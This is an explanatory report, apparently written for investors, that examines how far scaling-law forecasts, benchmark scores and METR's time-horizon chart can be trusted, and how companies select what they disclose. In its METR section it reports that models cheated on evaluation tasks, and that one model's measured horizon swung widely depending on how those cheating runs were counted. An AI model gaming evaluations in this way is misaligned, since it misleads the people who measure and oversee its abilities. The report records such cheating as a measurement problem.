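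Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation, doubted that interval in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's results, so they estimated them from a figure in DeepMind's paper that plotted each model by size and compute and coloured it by loss. Using the figure's file, they calculated size and compute from each point's position and matched its colour to the scale to find the loss. The scale had 256 colours, so they could recover the loss only to within about 0.01. They obtained 245 points, set aside five unusual ones with very little training text, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

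They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 240 points at random from their 240, allowing repeats, fitting the formula to the draw, and doing this 4,000 times. The spread of the answers indicates how far a different set of training runs might have moved the result. It gave an 80% interval for a about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the reported one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so an interval 50 times narrower would take 50^2, or 2,500, times as many. For 240 points, that is 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

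The constants differed as well.

| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

Within the range of the data, an investor would have seen almost no difference between the curves given by the original and new constants. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both sets of constants give a loss of 2.53. Outside that range, for a model a thousand times larger trained on a thousand times more text, the original constants give 1.79 and the new ones 1.88.

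The more serious of the two causes was that the fitting software, called an optimiser, had stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. An optimiser adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the mismatch between the formula and the data, and stops when a further step makes hardly any difference. The DeepMind team had averaged the mismatch across the data points instead of adding it up. Averaging across 400 points makes each improvement look 400 times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it had reached the best constants. During bootstrapping it stopped early on every draw, so the answers barely moved from their starting values and the interval looked extremely precise.

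The other cause was rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave it as 0.2849. The missing digits matter because the exponent applies to a very large number. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, rounding β down makes the text term about 13% too large and raises the predicted loss by about 0.04.

Restoring the digits removed more than four-fifths of the gap between the published fit and the best one, on the statistical measure that Besiroglu and colleagues used. The remaining gap was small on a plot but greatly changed the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Early stopping had led to constants that implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla itself on 20.

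Reading numbers from colours could have introduced errors into the reanalysis and widened its interval. In June 2026, Sun and Xiao (2026) addressed this objection in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using a different figure from the original paper with loss on the vertical axis. The figure's file contained drawing instructions that gave a precise position for each point, and their software extracted 115 points automatically. Refitting the formula gave a central estimate of about 0.50 for *a*, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with 0.001 in the original. They also reproduced the original's narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the finished answer instead of fitting it afresh, which they called an innocent explanation.

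The correction therefore doesn't change the advice to increase model size and text together, or the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula agrees with the paper's other two methods better than the original did. But the correction does change the published constants, and it shows that a was not known to within a thousandth, as claimed. For models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a range wide enough to matter for a large budget.

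### When the fitting method is biased

Early stopping was a mistake in carrying out a sound method, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a flaw in another Chinchilla method itself. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have also used this method. A developer picks a compute budget, trains models of various sizes on it, and plots loss against the logarithm of model size. The plot is called an IsoFLOP curve because every model on it used the same number of operations, or FLOPs. The curve is valley-shaped because a model that is too small can't make full use of its text, and one that is too large gets too little text. The developer fits a parabola to the curve and takes its lowest point as the best size. After repeating this for several budgets, the developer draws a line through the lowest points and extends it to estimate the best size for a much larger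 budget.

A parabola is symmetrical, but the real valley is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point lands slightly to one side of the true minimum. Czech and colleagues showed that this happens even with noise-free artificial data, which they calculated from the published Chinchilla formula. The error was a few per cent when the models ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, and well below one per cent when they ranged from half to double.

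In that test the error was the same at every budget, so it would not grow with extrapolation. Real experiments have further problems, such as a range of model sizes that is not centred on the best one. When Czech and colleagues recovered the points behind Meta's Llama 3 scaling law, fitting parabolas gave about 60% more text for the largest model than fitting the whole formula. Training on that much text would waste 6.5% of the compute, at an estimated cost of $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). The two methods nearly agreed after the researchers removed the budgets that were badly centred or had curves that were very flat near the minimum.

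A 60% error in the amount of training text wastes only 6.5% of the compute because the loss curve is fairly flat near its minimum. The bias is therefore a modest problem for an investor. A company that relied on the parabolas would get slightly less for its money, but its forecast of the loss would hardly change.

### Many curves through the same points

Quite different curves can fit the same points almost equally well, so a forecast can be wrong even if the developer measured every point accurately and the optimiser finished running. The table compares two curves with invented constants. The first is the hypothetical model from the opening section, with a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.05. The second has a floor of 1.9, an exponent of 0.0965 and a starting reducible loss of 0.607.

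| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with a floor of 1.5 | Loss with a floor of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.06 |

A company that had trained models only up to 1,000 times the starting compute could not tell these curves apart, because they differ by no more than the ordinary variation between training runs. But reaching a loss of 2.00 takes about a million times the starting compute on the first curve and about 130 million times on the second. A higher floor and a steeper exponent almost cancel out over the measured range, but not beyond it.

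Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for this effect in four real sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They fitted each set with the standard Chinchilla procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

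Some of that spread came from poor optimisation. The standard procedure left the mismatch 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, so it included curves that a better search would have excluded. But better software can't remove all of the spread. In an artificial example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

These factors come from the extremes, which Mlodozeniec and Frei were deliberately looking for, and most of the acceptable curves lie between them. Scaling curves are also so flat that a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. In the table, the two curves differ in loss by only 0.06 at a million times the starting compute. A forecast of the loss from a given amount of compute can therefore be fairly good while a forecast of the compute needed for a given loss is useless. Investors are usually more interested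 in the second kind, and a chart with a single curve doesn't show that it is less reliable. A company could address this by plotting the whole range of curves that fit its data about equally well.

### A long extrapolation that worked

Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin, an open AI research project, trained a series of models called Delphi, used the smaller ones to forecast the largest one's final loss, and recorded the forecast before the result was known. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Its training took about 10^23 operations, some 300 times the compute of the largest run used to make the forecast. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

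Marin had kept much more fixed than a company usually does between products. A single recipe set each model's size and training details from the compute budget, and the text came from the same mixture of sources. The forecasting method also mattered. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of the smaller Delphi runs to predict seven larger ones, which used between 10^21 and 10^23 operations. The ordinary Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 on average, while Marin's own forecast had missed by 0.018. A machine-learning method that the paper tried after the results were known missed by 0.009, but its error grew from 0.005 for the nearest runs to 0.032 for the furthest.

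Delphi was also among the four data sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different curves. The measurements alone did not determine the curve, so Marin's success depended on its other choices, including the recipe and how it fitted the data. An outsider who sees only the points on a company's chart can't tell whether the company has chosen equally well.

One successful prediction also doesn't guarantee another. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried part of Marin's procedure on ten of the Delphi compute budgets, using the models' prediction error on written solutions to school mathematics problems. It fitted the curve to the smallest models and tested it on the larger ones. The predictions became inaccurate when it left enough of the larger models out of the fit.

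Marin has since made another forecast, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for any one token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the project had predicted a loss of 2.252 before training began and that the finished model had a lower loss. The result was welcome, but the forecast was still wrong, and anyone could see the error because Marin had published the number first. A company that wanted investors to trust its scaling curve could likewise publish the loss it expects on a public text before a large training run, and the measured loss afterwards.

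## Checking the step from lower loss to useful ability

Even if a company forecasts its next model's loss as accurately as Marin did, investors don't know whether the model will do work that anyone pays for. A loss curve is evidence only that more compute lowers the loss. For that compute to earn revenue, the lower loss also has to raise scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the higher-scoring model has to do more useful work, and customers have to pay for that work.

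| Link | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Forecasts that matched large training runs | How far the curve extends |
| Loss to benchmark score | Accurate forecasts for some tests | Many other tests follow no simple curve |
| Benchmark score to work | Records of models doing real jobs | Jobs are messier than tests |
| Work to revenue | Company accounts | Prices, competition and the cost of checking |

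### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI forecast two kinds of result for GPT-4 before training finished, one of which was its final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to results from a series of smaller models, the largest of which used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the forecast proved very accurate. It measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. The extrapolation was about 30 times longer than Marin's.

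They also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in the language Python. This time the largest of the smaller models used about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers did not extrapolate the pass rate itself, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. They took its logarithm, averaged over a group of problems, and found roughly this relation:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

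C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report charts only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the other five forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This is good evidence that a laboratory can sometimes forecast a useful skill, but the method works only for tasks that small models can already do occasionally. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so the researchers used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. The formula can't forecast whether a new model will do something its predecessors could not do at all, which is often what investors hope for. OpenAI also published these forecasts along with the results, whereas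 Marin published its forecast before the result.

In a later test, forecasts were useful over a shorter range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. This worked as long as some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The result covers one benchmark and one set of models, so it doesn't set a general limit, but a company that forecasts a score across a thousandfold gap in compute should show that its method has worked across a gap that large before.

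### When scores don't follow the loss

HumanEval may have been a favourable case. The study that classed only 39% of tasks as predictable, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used results from an earlier project that had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 well-known tasks. For each task, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted the models' scores against their losses and looked for a simple curve:

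y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks came close to fitting this formula. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* lists the other 28. Nine had no trend and seven were too noisy. As the loss fell, scores changed direction on six tasks, got worse on four, and jumped on two.

The curve could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared much better than the other. On another test, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. A company can therefore change how much ability its models seem to gain from lower loss by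 measuring the loss on different text.

Small differences in procedure mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another research group and highlighted three where the patterns differed. Scores on a common-sense quiz went up and down in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, and the projects had used different numbers of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

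These results show that small models can be a poor guide to larger ones, with predictions that are too high or too low. They don't show that models stop improving. The small models' scores fell as their loss improved on some questions, including those from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and English questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. Yet GPT-4, a far larger model, had already scored at about the 88th percentile of human candidates on the LSAT and the 93rd on the SAT's reading and writing section. It also got 96.3% on a set of school science questions where the small models' scores had fluctuated. An investor who had extended the small-model trends would have badly underestimated GPT-4.

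### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call this emergence, and it worries forecasters because they can't predict the jump from the smaller models' scores. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the task, and that a different scoring method would show steady improvement.

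Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Three correct charts could show the same model's improvement very differently. A chart of accuracy per step would show a modest-looking rise from 90% to 99%. A chart of completed ten-step tasks would show a rise from 35% to about 90%, and a chart of completed hundred-step tasks would show a rise from almost zero to more than a third.

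This also helps explain why OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of p^10 is 10 times the logarithm of p, so a chart of logarithms has the same shape for the whole task as for a single step. The jump disappears, provided the researchers can measure the very low pass rates on the left of the chart.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than its predecessor did and still choose wrongly, because it has raised the probability of a wrong answer even more. Its score therefore also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers, which its average loss on ordinary text doesn't reveal. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for tests designed from the start so that scores can be predicted from scale.

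Choosing another score doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some tasks remained "stubbornly emergent". Even when the new score rises smoothly, customers may still see a jump in usefulness. A company that needs whole invoices processed correctly may have no use for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, but plenty of use for one that does so 99% of the time. The smooth score is better for forecasting, but the score for the whole task is usually more useful for judging what a model is worth, because it is closer to what the customer buys. A careful company would show both and explain how it gets from one to the other.

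### How METR built its time-horizon chart

The best-known chart of AI ability plots each model's time horizon rather than loss or compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) described it as a way to express AI systems' abilities in human terms.

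METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then tries each task six times, and researchers check the runs for cheating.

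Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. A model's horizon for 80% success is shorter, and if b is 1 it is a quarter of h. METR publishes both figures, with the models' release dates along the bottom of the chart.

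A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

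The early chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

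The individual estimates became much less certain as fewer tasks were left that the models couldn't do. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to *METR Benchmarking*, a page on metavert.io. The November update added longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them.

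The way cheating is counted can change the result even more. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR considered none of these figures robust. Any single figure quoted for that model reflects one of these choices, even if the source doesn't say which.

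### What critics and revisions changed

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks and much of its technical paper, but argued that the vertical axis "doesn't make much sense". How long a task takes a person depends on many things that may have little to do with how hard it is for a computer. Counting the words in a long passage takes people a long time, but a simple program does it almost instantly. They argued that GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another. They also objected that METR had tested only software tasks, while people on social media were using the chart to predict AI's progress at intellectual work in general.

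METR accepts much of this. It warns on its chart page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job, and that horizons for all valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knew the project would often be faster. In later work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. The different starting points support Marcus and Davis on what a single horizon means, but the similar growth suggests that the trend isn't limited to one set of software tasks.

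METR's estimates can change substantially with the choice of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which METR attributed to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new collection.

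In an outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it came close to the pattern METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Marcus and Davis were right that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, but Fithian's result doesn't make it meaningless.

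ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included uncertainty about the human task times that METR had treated as exact. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is because, if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart is too high but has the same slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

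The trend is therefore more dependable than the time horizon of any one model, though METR's revision shows that the trend still depends on which tasks are used. Marcus and Davis called it misguided to use the chart for predictions, but on software tasks, extending the original seven-month doubling would have given forecasts that were too cautious. However, the chart plots progress against dates rather than compute, so investors can't use it to work out what more compute would achieve.

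### From tests to paid work

Most jobs lack the clear instructions and definite right answers that METR's tasks have. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a computer marking it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* describes the same gap on SWE-bench, a popular test based on real software projects. Those projects' maintainers rejected half the code changes that had passed the test, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

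In its November update, METR tried to measure judgment directly by asking models to design new tests of AI ability, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. There are too few tasks of this kind to extrapolate a trend yet.

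Companies have better evidence because they can see their own staff using the models. OpenAI published some of it in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models. An average benchmark score would hide that difference, which matters to a customer who needs only one of those jobs done.

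*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare real work with forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the forecast time horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Faisal reports Naam's horizons for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

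Naam's comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't refute METR's measurements. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap could come from that conversion. The 80% threshold is also demanding for real work, because no model can reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as described. Udinmwen's figure of 46% on tasks of two to four hours makes the same agents look much more useful than a 16-minute horizon does. A buyer needs to know how often a model succeeds on the buyer's own tasks and how much damage a failure does.

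Outsiders often can't examine the best evidence on real work, even when an independent organisation has seen it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The revenue from useful work depends on more than the model's ability. Suppose a completed task is worth $100 to a customer, each attempt costs $20 to run, and checking each result takes $20 worth of someone's time. At 50% success, 100 attempts produce $5,000 of value and cost $4,000, a surplus of $1,000. At 80% success, they produce $8,000 at the same cost, and the surplus is four times as large. A modest gain in reliability could therefore lead to a large gain in revenue. But if three competitors sell equally good models, customers may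 keep most of that surplus through lower prices.

Heavy use alone doesn't show that lower loss has led to useful ability either. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. That suggests they find the agents valuable, but when an AI company's own staff use its agents, the spending brings in no money from customers. Friar reported that OpenAI's revenue grew alongside its computing capacity, which is more direct evidence that people pay for AI. It doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from the capacity to serve more customers.

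### Does intelligence equal the log of resources?

In a blog post of February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the intelligence of an AI model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As a formula, this would be

I = k log R + c

where I is intelligence, R is resources, and k and c are constants. If it is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. OpenAI's charts for o1 had this shape over the range they covered, with test accuracy in place of intelligence.

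Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for example, looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10%, but both got the same mark on a school English literature exam. People preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

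Whether Altman's rule holds therefore depends on the scale. The table uses the hypothetical model from the opening section, which has a loss floor of 1.5. The time horizon is also invented, starting at one hour and tripling with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Gain from each tenfold increase in compute | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the natural logarithm of the reducible loss | 0.115 every time | Yes |
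| Reduction in the loss | 0.11, then 0.10, then 0.09 | No, the gains shrink |
| Accuracy on a test | Must shrink near 100% | Only over part of the range |
| Time horizon | 2 hours, then 6, then 18 | No, the gains grow |

The rule holds in the top row because a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The rule would also hold for the logarithm of the time horizon, since the logarithm of a quantity that triples each time rises in equal steps. But if Altman's supporters are free to choose the scale after seeing the results, they can make the rule fit almost any steady improvement, so it predicts nothing.

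To test the statement, someone would first have to fix the scale and explain why equal steps on it mean equal gains. They would also need a single measure of resources that combines training and running, such as total operations or dollars at constant prices, and a series of models that differed only in those resources. If going from 10 to 100 units added clearly more or less than going from 100 to 1,000, the statement would be false for that scale.

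Altman also argued in his post that equal steps in intelligence are worth more and more to society. Investors depend heavily on this claim, because with logarithmic returns each new step would otherwise cost ten times as much as the last for the same benefit. They can look for evidence of it without defining intelligence by comparing how much more customers pay for each new model's work with how much more that work costs to produce.

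## Asking who chose the results and what they gain

Someone at the company chose to publish the loss curve, benchmark score or revenue figure that investors see, and could have published a different result or nothing. Readers can't see the unpublished results, but they can ask what the company stood to gain or lose by publishing them.

### What a steep line brings in and what it costs

Suppose a company wants to raise $10 billion. If investors value the company at $400 billion, including the new money, its existing owners give up 2.5% of it. If a good chart persuades investors that the company is worth $500 billion, the owners give up only 2%, and the extra 0.5% they keep is worth $2.5 billion. Even a popularity ranking can affect this much money. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment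 based on the scores on a single leaderboard.

A steep line also helps a company attract customers, who would rather not build their software around a model that will soon fall behind, and researchers, who often have several job offers and may take part of their pay in shares. Officials who decide on power supplies, export rules or safety laws are more likely to listen to a company that seems to be leading.

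But publishing can also hurt a company. Rivals can learn from a chart with a numbered compute axis how much the company spent and what it got, and a description of the method can help them avoid the same failed experiments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, suggests that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage worth keeping secret. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Test results about a model's dangers could also help people who later sue.

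Companies also have reasons to understate their results. A steep line that pleases investors may alarm a regulator. Apart from any legal penalty, a company that misses its own forecast will have a harder time persuading investors to believe the next one, so an executive who expects a model to reach a loss of 2.0 might promise only 2.1. Knowing that a company is self-interested therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is overstating or understating its results. That depends on the audience, and a company is more likely to exaggerate its models' performance in a pitch deck than in a submission to a safety regulator.

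### When silence should count against a company

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will find it hard to keep that quality secret. Suppose the latest training runs of five AI companies are worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 billion. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it. Investors know the five figures but not which company each one belongs to.

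If all five companies publish nothing, investors will pay the average, $30 billion, for any of them. The $50 billion company does better by publishing. The average of the other four is $25 billion, so the $40 billion company publishes too, which lowers the average again. This continues until only the $10 billion company has nothing to gain from publishing, and investors can infer its value from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

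Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. The company must have the information, and investors must know that it does. A company that trained each model only once, for example, has no error bars to hide. Publishing must also cost the company little. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia analysed the case where publishing is costly, for instance because it helps competitors. Suppose that publishing costs each of the five companies $12 billion in lost advantage. The $50 billion company still publishes, because it keeps $38 billion instead of the $30 billion it would get by staying silent. The $40 billion company also publishes, because it keeps $28 billion, which is more than the $25 billion average of those still silent. But the $30 billion company stays silent, because it would keep only $18 billion by publishing and investors will pay $20 billion for a silent company.

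| Cost of publishing | Companies that publish | Average value of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50, $40, $30 and $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $12 billion | $50 and $40 billion | $20 billion |
| $30 billion | None | $30 billion |

In the last row, a reader can infer nothing from the company's silence. So when something is missing from a chart, a reader should ask how much disclosing it would have harmed the company. Rivals learn little from the number of training runs behind a curve, or from whether the company left any out, so silence about these should count heavily. Rivals could learn a lot from the amount of compute or the mixture of training text, so silence about those is weaker evidence. That evidence is stronger if the company could have shown the figures to an outside tester in confidence and chose not to.

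*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes another exception, which arises when a company doesn't know what its audience wants. Even with excellent results, a company may prefer to say nothing if some readers of a steep curve will invest and others will demand stricter rules.

### Statements that nobody can check

Unravelling requires proof, and executives offer none for much of what they tell investors. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of talk in 1982. Suppose the right investment in a laboratory's next model is between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. The chief executive knows the right amount, and investors want to provide it, but the chief executive wants $10 billion more and can lie without penalty. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual investment and the amount that side prefers.

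If investors believed exact figures, the chief executive would add $10 billion to the true one. Investors would learn to subtract it, the chief executive would add more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Vague words can still carry some. The chief executive can credibly say only that the model is "promising", if it deserves less than $30 billion, or "outstanding", if it deserves more. Investors respond with the middle of the range, $15 billion for "promising" and $65 billion for "outstanding". A chief executive whose model deserves exactly $30 billion would like to receive $40 billion, which is $25 billion from either response, and so has no reason to prefer either word. If the model deserves less, $15 billion is closer to what the chief executive wants, and if it deserves more, $65 billion is closer, so there is no reason to lie in either case.

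If the chief executive wants at least $25 billion too much, even the two words carry no information, and investors provide $50 billion whatever they hear. A statement such as "we see no sign of progress slowing" is probably close to this case when the speaker wants as much money as possible whether or not progress is slowing. The statement is more informative if the speaker will need the same investors next year, could face legal penalties for a false statement, or includes a figure that someone can check.

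### How choosing the best result inflates it

A company can also mislead investors with accurately reported figures. Suppose it builds 27 equally good models and tests each once. The test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 10 points of the true value. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be 20 points too high on average.

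The general formula for the expected excess is

excess = s × m(N)

where s is the standard deviation of the error, N is the number of equal models, and m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve:

m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N−1 draws all fall below x. For 27 models, m(N) is almost exactly 2.

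| Equal models tested | Average excess of the best score, with 10 points of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 25 |

The first few extra attempts add the most, so even a company that tested five models has a noticeable advantage over one that tested a single model. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because the staff may believe they have found their best model.

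Companies can select tests as well as models. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 benchmarks, and each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The company could then chart only that benchmark, and the chart would be accurate. A company drawing a scaling curve can also choose which training runs to include and which text to measure the loss on. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text could reverse a comparison.

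The remedy is to test the winning model again on new questions. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score will be right on average. A company that reports how many models it tried and the winner's second score has dealt with most of the problem.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over its rival should win about 53% of votes between them, and a 100-point lead should win about 64%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

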